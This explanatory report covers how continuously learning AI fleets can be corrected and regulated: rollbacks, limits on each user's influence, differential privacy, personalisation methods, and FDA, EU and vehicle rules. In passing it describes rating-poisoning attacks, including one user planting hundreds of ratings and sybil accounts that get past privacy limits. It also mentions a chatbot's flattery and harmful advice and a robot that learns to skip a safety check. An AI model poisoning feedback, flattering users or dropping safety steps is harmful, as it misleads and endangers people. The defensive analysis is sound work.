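OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025), a programmer and AI blogger, quoted release notes saying that existing conversations would switch to the closest version of GPT-5. Many users protested, and the next day OpenAI announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. The following week, it put GPT-4o back in the menu by default for all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed the model again.

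On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT is so large that this could be hundreds of thousands of people. GPT-4o stayed available through the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed the #Keep4o protest. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had become attached to it as a companion. Lai found that the loss of choice did much to turn individual complaints into a collective campaign. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users tried to recreate the model themselves.

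OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o shows how a behaviour can outlast the model that had it. OpenAI wrote that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But OpenAI was replacing a whole model, and many users had good reasons to like it, so they weren't simply defending a fault.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that users' attachment to a model makes later safety updates politically or commercially difficult. It is reasonable for a company to give long notice before retiring an old model, but if the model is encouraging people to stop taking their medication, a long notice period prolongs the harm.

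### What a rollback doesn't touch

Much of what a faulty version produces is stored outside the model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, users have been able to save ChatGPT's responses in a project as material for later chats since February 2026. If a saved response contains a bad habit, the restored model may read and copy it. Custom instructions that people wrote to get round a fault also remain, and may have odd effects once the fault is gone. For example, a user who told the chatbot to "write more, your answers are too short" will get very long answers from a version that was never too brief.

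Shared memories have to be cleaned up separately. An agent's notes should also carry a version tag, so that the company can find the ones a faulty version wrote. Deleting the obvious note may not be enough. In the hospital agent's case, saved code kept applying rules that were no longer in the accompanying text.

The effects of actions are the hardest to undo. A company can restore a kitchen robot's old control program in a minute, but that won't mend a glass the robot broke or heal a hand it burned. If Composer left out a security check for ten days, the unsafe code is now in its customers' products, and each customer has to find and repair it. Under OpenAI's rules, updated in September 2025, its agents should prefer reversible approaches and keep irreversible actions to a minimum.

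### Is a fleet easier to correct than a population of people?

In one important respect, a behaviour that has spread is easier to correct in machines than in people. A manufacturer can correct a million cars that run the same software with one update, whereas a government has to persuade a million drivers with a dangerous habit one at a time, and some will never change. OpenAI's withdrawal of the o4-mini version shows how quickly this can work. OpenAI also accidentally lowered a setting that controlled how long GPT-5.2 could think, and restored it for everyone on 4 February 2026.

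That second mistake had lasted 25 days, however, and it affected everyone who used the setting at the same time. People's bad habits usually spread more slowly, and those who haven't picked one up can object to it. Central control doesn't help anyone notice a fault, though it makes correction fast once someone has.

Taking back a behaviour works best when the developer knows what went wrong, still has a clean version, and runs every copy on its own servers. It works less well when users want to keep the behaviour or when the harm is permanent, and it largely stops working when people run their own copies. In August 2025, OpenAI released two models whose weights anyone could download. If it found a fault in them, it could publish a corrected version but could not make people install it.

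## How can a fleet learn without taking on everyone's quirks?

A developer can limit how much each user influences an update, where a lesson applies, or how far the whole model moves. To choose well, the developer first has to decide who each lesson is for. Suppose a chatbot's feedback for one day includes the following:

| Feedback | Who should get the lesson |
|---|---|
| The advice on unblocking a sink mixed two cleaners that give off poisonous gas | Everyone |
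| Tables are unreadable with a screen reader | People who use screen readers |
| More proverbs, please | The user who asked |
| Paid thumbs-ups for a brand of vitamin pill | Nobody |

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) suggests a rule for sorting such lessons. Style, tone, length and format can vary from person to person, because they mainly affect the person who gets the answer. Factual accuracy, safety information and anything that could harm other people should be the same for everyone. For political questions and emotional conversations, which fall in between, a system should personalise only with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what it has learned about them.

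The rule is easy to apply to the cleaners and the proverbs. It is harder to apply to the screen readers, because the chatbot often can't tell who uses one. But with a lesson for the whole group, each new blind user wouldn't have to teach the chatbot about tables.

### Limiting each user's influence

The simplest limit is a cap on how many examples each user can contribute. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes a version that selects no more than a set number of examples per user before training starts. In the accordion example, three enthusiasts gave 240 of the 300 ratings on accordion repair. With a cap of five ratings per person on each topic, they would contribute 15. If the other 60 ratings came from 60 different people, the enthusiasts' share would fall from 80% to 20%.

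A cap like this would also weaken the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, in which one user planted hundreds of ratings. But it applies per account, so a seller of vitamin pills with 48 accounts could still submit 240 ratings.

Developers can also change how they combine the feedback. Suppose ten users give an answer these scores:

0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7

The mean is 0.5. The median, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth scores, is also 0.5. If the last user gives a score of 10 instead of 0.7, the mean rises to 1.43, but the median stays at 0.5. A trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest scores before averaging the rest, also stays at 0.5. A thumbs-up can't be this extreme, but the change to a model's weights calculated from one user's data can be.

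Kleine Buening and colleagues, who showed how much damage one dishonest rater can do, also proposed a defence based on the median. Their method estimates separately what each rater wants, then takes the median of the estimates and allows for uncertainty. They proved that the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to

√(d ÷ n)

where d is the number of features of an answer that the raters care about and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. With four times as many comparisons, the possible gain is about half as large. The guarantee is weaker if a rater's comparisons cover only a small part of what the model might do, which is likely for real users, who rate only what they happen to ask about.

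### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits each person's influence through random noise. Computer scientists developed it to stop people from learning about an individual from the results of an analysis, but a model that reveals little about whether someone's data was used can't have learned much from that person alone. The user-level version requires that

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

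Here D and D′ are two training sets that are identical except that one lacks a single user's data. M is the training process, and S is any set of models it might produce. Adding or removing one user's data can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. As *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise, and developers usually set δ well below one divided by the number of users.

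Let S be all the models that recommend the seller's vitamin pills. If training without the seller's data has a 1% chance of producing such a model, and δ is negligible, then adding the seller's data can raise that chance to at most 2.7% when ε is 1, or 1.1% when ε is 0.1.

The usual training method is called DP-SGD, which *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) describes for single examples. Applied to users, it has four steps:

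1. Calculate the change in the weights that each user's data calls for.
2. Shrink any change that is larger than a fixed size to that size.
3. Add the changes together, along with enough random noise to hide any one of them.
4. Update the model with the result.

The noise matters less when more people contribute to each update, so the method needs very large batches of data. It therefore suits a popular chatbot better than a small fleet of robots. Even with large batches, the model often performs somewhat worse than one trained without noise.

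How well a privacy guarantee protects someone also depends on what it covers. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) points out that the guarantee for VaultGemma, a language model, applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A person who wrote 100 such sequences would have much weaker protection than someone who wrote one.

The guarantee also weakens when people cooperate. With an ε of 0.1 per user, 50 accounts acting together can multiply the chance of an outcome by e^5, or about 148, so the guarantee gives no protection against an outcome that already had a 1% chance. Frequent updates weaken it too, because the privacy loss adds up each time a developer uses the same person's data. If someone's data goes into 48 updates in ten days, each with an ε of 0.1, simple addition gives a total ε of 4.8. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but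 it still grows with every update.

### The cost to a minority

Suppose ten people score an answer that contains a table. Eight like it and give it 0.8. The other two are blind, can't read the table and give the answer −5. The mean is −0.36, so training on the mean would discourage tables for everyone. The median is 0.8, and would be even if the two blind people had given −500, so systems trained on the median would keep giving tables to everyone, including people who can't read them.

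Differential privacy can also keep the fleet from learning from the same two people, because the noise it adds may hide a lesson that few people support. A developer could try to protect such small groups by exempting them from these limits, but the seller of vitamin pills would then have a good reason to pretend to belong to one.

None of these methods would have done much about ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 either, because they limit the influence of a few people, and many users liked the flattery. They also produce one answer for everyone, which doesn't work when eight people want tables and two need lists.

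### Sorting lessons by where they apply

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, describe a method called SLIFT that tries to work out how widely each piece of feedback should apply. Suppose someone asks for advice on unblocking a sink in under 100 words and gets a 200-word table. They reply, "That's too long, and I'd prefer a list. Also, write a poem about my cat." SLIFT uses a language model to split this reply into separate points and sort them into three types:

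- **Fix** is something every correct answer to the original request must do, such as staying under 100 words.
- **Spec** is an optional improvement, such as using a list.
- **Null** gives no useful lesson about the original request, like the poem.

The sorting model receives only the original request and one point at a time. It is instructed not to treat a user's later demand for something as evidence that the original request required it.

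SLIFT then uses LoRA to train two small add-ons to the model, the Generalist and the Specialist. The Generalist learns from the Fix points and writes a draft. The Specialist learns from the Spec points. Given the request and the draft, it either leaves the draft alone or suggests an improvement, which the Generalist makes.

Li and colleagues tested SLIFT on two models, using simulated feedback and 15,000 examples of feedback from real conversations. In the real feedback, fewer than a fifth of the points were Fixes. Over 40% were optional preferences, and nothing reliable could be learned from the rest. If that is typical, a system that turns every correction into a general rule will mostly learn rules that shouldn't apply generally.

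The table shows how often Qwen3-8B followed every instruction in a standard set of test prompts after learning from the real feedback in different ways.

| What the model learned from | Prompts on which it followed every instruction |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 82.6% |
| Whole replies, unsorted | 79.8% |
| Fix and Spec points, both as default behaviour | 82.9% |
| Fix and Spec points, kept separate (SLIFT) | 86.4% |
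| The same, but with no examples of leaving a draft alone | 72.2% |

In the last row, a Specialist trained only on drafts that needed changes made the model much worse than it was before any learning. In the full version of SLIFT, the Specialist changed fewer than 20% of the answers in every test.

The sorting is sometimes wrong. Another language model checked 500 of the Fix labels from real feedback and classified 44 of them as optional preferences. About one Fix in 11 might therefore make one person's preference the default for everyone.

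SLIFT also applies lessons according to the task, not the user. That works for a lesson like "emails to busy managers should be easy to scan". It doesn't help a blind user who never mentions a screen reader, because the Specialist is instructed not to assume preferences it can't observe. Li and colleagues measured answer quality but didn't directly test whether one user's preferences reached other people.

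### Steering one model separately for each user

Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, keep each user's lessons separate. Their method never changes the model's weights. It looks at a user's past conversations and compares the model's internal activity during its first reply with its activity during a later reply, after the user has asked for changes. The average difference over all of the user's conversations is that user's steering vector, a list of numbers that represents how they tend to want answers to change. The system adds a small multiple of it when the model answers that user again:

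new activity = usual activity + α × the user's steering vector

The number α sets the vector's strength, and at zero the model behaves as usual. If a user often asks for missing steps in explanations, the vector should push later answers towards including them, even on subjects the user has never raised.

The team tested this with 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. A language model played each user in 60 conversations with the chatbot, which was not given the profile. Another model was given the profile and compared answers on ten new topics, without being told which answers had been steered. On Qwen3-8B, the best version of the method raised the average Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players, from 1364 to 1605, a gap that corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons. A model four times as large gave a similar result.

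It is less clear how personal the improvement was. When the researchers steered answers with another user's vector, the rating was only 32 to 105 points lower than with the user's own, depending on the settings and the model. With that gap, the user's own vector would win about 55% to 65% of comparisons. So the vectors probably captured some changes that most of the simulated users would have liked. This check covered only five users, and none of the tests involved real people.

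This confines a fondness for proverbs to one account, but it also confines useful corrections. If one user teaches the chatbot not to recommend mixing two cleaners, everyone else still gets the dangerous advice. A single vector also can't represent a preference that depends on the situation, such as wanting tables at work but not at home. Wang and colleagues warn that vectors may need recalculating whenever the model changes, which would be inconvenient for a company that releases a new version every five hours.

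### Combining updates from people who disagree

Similar data tends to arrive together, which is another problem for a shared model that learns continuously. Most of a chatbot's users might be European in the morning and American in the evening. If the model trains on each group in turn, it may adapt so much to the latest group that it gets worse for the previous one.

Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Task Vector Descent*, train the model on one group as usual, but then keep only part of the change:

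new weights = old weights + λ × (weights after training − old weights)

With λ at 1, this is ordinary training. Suppose a weight starts at 0, one user's feedback pulls it to 1, and the next user's pulls it to −1. Ordinary training leaves the weight at −1, where the last user's feedback put it. With λ at 0.2, the weight moves to 0.2 after the first user and to −0.04 after the second, so neither user's feedback takes over.

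In the test closest to fleet learning, a language model played users who had six style preferences between them. Some were opposites, such as wanting answers to open with praise and wanting no praise at all. The model being trained handled 4, 8 or 16 requests in a row from one user before moving to another. For all three run lengths, keeping part of each update gave a better average result than keeping all of it. The best λ was 0.4 for runs of four requests and 0.2 for the longer runs, which makes sense because a longer run gives one user more time to pull the model away from the others' preferences.

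Slower learning explains only part of the advantage. When GPT-2, a small, old model, was trained on long runs of one kind of text at a time, ordinary training improved its predictions by 0.386 bits per token. Making each training step 60% as large raised the improvement to 0.412, but taking full-sized steps and keeping 60% of the total change raised it to 0.463.

The method makes less difference if a company can wait and shuffle everyone's data together. When GPT-2's training switched to a different kind of text after every batch, keeping the whole update worked best. Partial updates can fail badly when the two sets of weights are very far apart. Baumann and colleagues mixed the weights of a general model with those of a version that had trained on trillions of tokens of code. The two models solved 63.4% and 68.8% of a set of programming problems, but a mixture 40% of the way from the first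 to the second solved only 18.2%.

The method can't satisfy opposite preferences either. If some users want praise and others don't, a model that compromises may please nobody, but the compromise does prevent the last person who complained from setting the style for everyone.

### Limiting how far the model moves

Developers can also penalise any change from a reference model, usually a saved checkpoint. Training then aims for a high value of

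reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the reference model's, and β sets how much that counts. For a single habit, with rate p in the new model and q in the reference, it is

KL = p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

If the reference model uses proverbs in 1% of answers and the new model uses them in 2%, the KL divergence is about 0.004. If the new model uses them in 10%, the divergence is about 0.14, or 37 times as much, so the penalty discourages big changes far more than small ones.

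SLIFT includes a penalty of this kind, which keeps the Generalist close to the original model wherever the Fix points don't require a change. Zhao and colleagues used a similar penalty against cheating. But developers don't always use one. Baumann and colleagues, for example, left it out of their reinforcement learning runs.

The choice of reference model matters a great deal. Suppose a company sets a limit of 0.004 on the KL for proverbs, and feedback pushes the rate up as far as the limit allows at every release. The table compares the results of keeping the original model as the reference with those of using the latest release each time.

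| Releases | Reference stays fixed | Reference resets at every release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% |
| 8 | 2% | 19% |
| 16 | 2% | 52% |

With resets, the chatbot uses a proverb in more than half its answers after 16 releases, even though every release met the limit. At one update every five hours, that would take just over three days. The rule would not stop the rate from rising further towards 100%.

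A fixed reference prevents this, but it also holds back improvements the company wants. One reasonable compromise is to limit how far each release can move from both the previous release and an older checkpoint, and to replace the older checkpoint only after people have reviewed the changes and decided to keep them.

The penalty is normally an average, like an overall test result, so it can miss a change that affects few people even when the reference is fixed. If a habit rises from 1% to 10% among 2% of users and stays the same for everyone else, the average KL is about 0.003, which is within the limit.

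That is one reason to evaluate each version separately for different groups before releasing it. The company could use two measures from Baumann and colleagues, both of which compare the updated model with a frozen copy of the starting model. The first measures how much the model has improved for the group it has just learned from, and the second measures its average improvement for all the other groups. If an update helps the first group and harms the rest, the company could withhold it or restrict it to the people who asked for it.

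### Personal or pooled preferences?

Gârbacea argues that developers should largely stop pooling users' preferences and let models learn what each person wants, because a pooled model serves an average user who may not exist.

Pooling can serve a minority badly even on a single question, and the problem gets worse with more preferences. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on each of three unrelated matters, such as directness, formality and length. A model that always follows the majority will suit only 21.6% of people on all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and the other 78.4% will be in the minority on at least one.

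One objection is that separate models for billions of people would cost too much. Gârbacea replies that small add-ons are cheap to store and run, and cites a system that can serve thousands of them from a single processor. Another objection is that nobody could audit billions of different chatbots. The answer is "bounded personalization", which lets style vary while keeping the rules on accuracy and safety the same.

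The strongest objection to the proposal is that personalisation moves the problem from the fleet to the individual. One model told Mateo, a simulated restaurant owner, to yell at his staff more. A personal model could learn to give the same advice if he rewarded it. The habit would stay in his account, so it wouldn't harm other users, but they also wouldn't see it, and their complaints and ratings could no longer correct it.

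Gârbacea accepts that personalised models could manipulate people, surround them with views they already hold and discourage them from changing their minds, but considers these risks manageable. Much depends on whether a developer can separate style from substance, which is hard in cases such as flattery. Praise is a matter of tone, which the proposal would let each user choose, but telling someone that a bad business plan is brilliant is also a factual error.

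*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google DeepMind, reports an experiment on how personalisation affects people. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that had no memory of earlier days, one that had summaries of the previous conversations, or one that had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

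People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, and rated it as more competent and more useful. Personalisation made no clear difference to these ratings. The average closeness scores were 4.16 without it, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the questionnaire. The researchers conclude that the changes came mainly from repeated exposure. But everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the results can't show how people's feelings would have changed over five days without one.

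Personalisation did affect some other results. The rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster when the chatbot remembered them, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than other people did. On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing than the unpersonalised group to follow the chatbot's advice, but the gap then narrowed. This gap may have come from the wording of the chatbot's instructions, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet. The memory group and the unpersonalised group became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, but the questionnaire group didn't.

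These results suggest that a company can't prevent people from growing attached to a chatbot just by turning off its memory. They are less informative about the restaurant owner, because Akbulut and colleagues gave the chatbot information about each person but didn't train it on what that person rewarded. Five days of assigned topics is also a short time for someone to lose touch with people who disagree with them.

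## What do the rules require of a system that keeps changing?

Under product-safety law, approval usually applies to the version of a device or car that a regulator or testing firm examined. A fleet that keeps learning never reaches a final version. If each release of a system that updates every five hours needed a 90-day review, its maker would have produced another 432 versions by the time the first review ended.

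China forbids medical devices from learning after sale, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. A device's algorithm must stay locked, so that identical inputs always give identical results, and its maker must submit major changes for review. American and European rules are more flexible because they let a maker describe future changes in advance.

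### Plans for changing a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such a description a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the structure of the FDA's December 2024 edition, in which a plan has three parts:

- a description of each planned change, including how often it will happen, whether software or a person will make it, and whether it will reach every device or only certain hospitals or patients
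- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can change the device without a new submission if the plan lists the change and the maker follows the protocol. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy and accepting images from another make of scanner. The device's intended use has to stay the same.

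The FDA gives the hypothetical example of software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to release a version retrained to reduce false alarms, as long as it still catches nearly as many real emergencies as the original did. If retraining also enables the software to predict instability before it starts, the maker can't market it for that purpose without a new submission, because the plan included no way of testing those predictions.

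In that example the maker noticed the surprise and wanted to sell it, but an unwanted habit may go unnoticed if no test covers it. The FDA's approach would still catch some slow drift, because makers should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The plan should also commit the maker to withholding any change that fails its tests for reasons the maker can't resolve.

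After release, the FDA expects makers to monitor safety and performance. Its questions include how they will spot worse results in a subgroup of patients, how they will stop anyone from adding malicious training data, and whether they have criteria or a plan for a rollback. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) includes monitoring and rollback criteria in its summary of the current version of the guidance. These are recommendations, and the 2024 edition attaches the words "if applicable" to the rollback question. But a maker that departs from an authorised plan will generally be breaking the law, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

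There is no well-known example of an authorised device that keeps learning by itself in use. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, and suggests that makers set clear limits on those updates. But *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing medical AI that changes, describes devices on the market as "generally locked" after authorisation. The FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026, so there may be exceptions, but continuous learning is not normal practice.

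Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, shows how a plan works for a locked device, as opposed to a model that changes overnight because of the previous day's ratings. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that Fibresolve's developers retrained it under an authorised plan. The update had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original device, and the developers also compared its results for subgroups of patients with those of the previous version.

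### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many products and services, but its main rules on learning after sale apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these rules (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems with certain uses in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law.

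Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on sale. These systems generally stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether a year of small learned updates would together count as a significant change.

Many of the systems that learn most from their users fall outside the high-risk category. A general chatbot or a coding agent isn't high-risk just because millions of people use it, though a version sold for choosing between job applicants could be. The high-risk rules would therefore probably not have covered ChatGPT's flattery, even if they had applied in April 2025. Even in the listed fields, systems that pose no significant risk are exempt, including some that only do narrow procedural tasks, but the exemptions don't cover systems that build profiles of people. In products, AI that serves only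 convenience or efficiency doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Separate rules cover the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

Article 15 of the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires developers of high-risk systems that go on learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops. In these loops, biased outputs influence a system's later inputs. The rule would fit a hiring tool that trains on its own past choices, much as ChatGPT trained on its own answers about goblins. It fits less obviously when a habit comes from users' ratings, since a rating is a person's judgement of an output.

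Article 15 also requires, where appropriate, protection against deliberate manipulation of training data. That should cover the vitamin seller who pays for thumbs-ups. But a user who gives a thumbs-up to a system's bad habit because they like it isn't attacking the system, so the rule offers little protection in that case.

A provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must also show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider planned them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

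Suppose a recruitment tool's documentation allows monthly retraining to improve how well the tool matches nurses to hospital jobs. An update that does this needs no new assessment. If the update also makes the tool reject people who have taken time off to raise children, the provider probably can't skip the assessment, because the exception covers planned changes to the system and its performance, not every change that results from planned retraining.

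Article 72 of the AI Act requires systems to be monitored after sale. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented AI Act including monitoring requirements* describes this duty as actively collecting data on how a system performs and using them to check that it still complies. Recital 155 calls this monitoring key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to "learn" after sale.

### Cars that change overnight

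Car regulators have more experience with software that reaches a whole fleet. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) applies in many countries but not in the US. Authorities approve each type of vehicle and certify its maker's process for managing software updates. For every update, the maker must record its purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it affects their compliance, and confirmation that it has passed its tests. The maker must also determine whether the original test results still cover the updated vehicle. If they don't, the approval may need to change.

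Each approved system in a car can have an identification number that anyone with the right equipment can read. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* gives the example of a number that shows whether a car's steering software matches the approved version. A similar number for a chatbot or a robot would help when a model changes but keeps the same name.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles and don't need approval beforehand. If a vehicle turns out to have a safety defect, the maker must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and offer a free remedy, and NHTSA can order a recall. The remedy can be a software update. In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because its Full Self-Driving software let them roll slowly through some junctions where they should have stopped. Tesla switched this behaviour off with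 a remote update, so owners didn't have to visit a garage.

Tesla had deliberately built rolling stops into the software as a feature, which made them fairly easy to remove. If the cars had instead learned the habit from drivers who roll through stop signs, there might have been no feature to switch off, and Tesla would have had to retrain the software or return to a version without the habit.

### Three households teach a robot a shortcut

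Suppose a home robot is meant to stop and look behind it before backing away from a dishwasher. Three households find the pause annoying and press thumbs-up whenever the robot skips it. Hardly anyone else rates this movement, so after the next update every robot in the fleet reverses without looking. One of them knocks over an elderly man, who breaks his hip.

In the EU, the robot would probably count as machinery. The Omnibus removed machinery from the AI Act's full high-risk regime, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements have to reflect the Act's rules on feedback loops, monitoring and incident reports. Article 43, which contains the exception for planned learning, is not among the rules they must reflect, so machinery law's own rules would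 presumably decide whether the update needed a new assessment.

If the new requirements follow the AI Act closely and the robot counts as high-risk, the manufacturer has to notice the shortcut through its own monitoring. The households have no such duty, because the Act exempts people who use AI for personal purposes. There may be nothing to report before the accident, since a robot that reverses carelessly without hitting anyone hasn't caused a serious incident.

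The manufacturer must report the injury to the national market surveillance authority as soon as it has established a link with the robot, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so within 15 days of learning about the injury, or within ten if the man has died. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which could include ordering a correction such as a rollback.

The manufacturer must also investigate without delay and take corrective action. But it must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the robot in a way that could obscure the cause. Updates every few hours could easily overwrite the evidence, so the manufacturer would need to save the faulty checkpoint before replacing it.

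The FDA's rules would apply only if the robot were a medical device, such as one sold to care for patients at home. If its plan allowed retraining to make the robot faster but didn't allow the robot to skip safety checks, the update would depart from the plan. The manufacturer would have to report the broken hip. But as *AEGIS* points out, a gradual decline in performance isn't in itself a reportable event, so the FDA might not learn of the decline until someone got hurt.

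If the robot were a car, UN Regulation 156 would require its maker to record what the update might affect. Because the maker didn't know that the update also changed how the robot reverses, it could honestly record only "loads dishwashers faster".

| Rules | Who must notice | Who must report | Who may order a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU machinery law, if it follows the AI Act | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, after a serious incident | The market surveillance authority |
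| FDA, if the robot were a medical device | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, after a serious injury | The FDA, through a recall or the courts |
| UN Regulation 156, if it were a car | The manufacturer, before release | The manufacturer, if the update affects the approval | The approval authority, which can withdraw approval |
| US vehicle rules, if it were a car | The manufacturer, though NHTSA can investigate | The manufacturer, once it has identified a safety defect | NHTSA, by ordering a recall |

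All four regimes depend heavily on the manufacturer noticing the shortcut. An ordinary home robot in the US would come under general consumer-product law, because it is neither a medical device nor a car.

### Too slow, or too broad?

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a 2026 paper on EU law, argues that plans help only with changes a maker can foresee when applying for approval, which is often impossible for new kinds of AI. It also reports that the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell devices with fixed models that don't learn, though data drift can make these models less accurate.

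This objection is strong against reviewing every version but weaker against plans. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, argues that without plans, repeated reviews would create bottlenecks and delay improvements for patients. A plan could even cover updates every five hours if the tests ran automatically, but it couldn't make the evidence arrive sooner. If doctors take three months to learn that a device has been missing tumours, the version responsible will be hundreds of updates old.

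Other critics worry that a vague plan could allow almost any change. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed a description of future changes must be. For most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system, the provider also carries out its own conformity assessment, so no outside body has to review the plan before the system goes on sale.

If the robot's manufacturer had planned to retrain on household feedback "as long as the robot completes 95% of its tasks", the shortcut would have passed easily, since a robot that doesn't stop to look will probably finish at least as many tasks. The update would have failed if the plan had also required the robot to look behind it in every reversing test.

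To keep plans from becoming too broad, the FDA recommends limiting them to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an authorised plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". But specific tests catch only the shortcuts that someone has thought of. A plan could also limit how far any release may differ from the version the regulator examined. This would catch some of the other shortcuts, but a limit on the average difference could easily miss a change to one movement.
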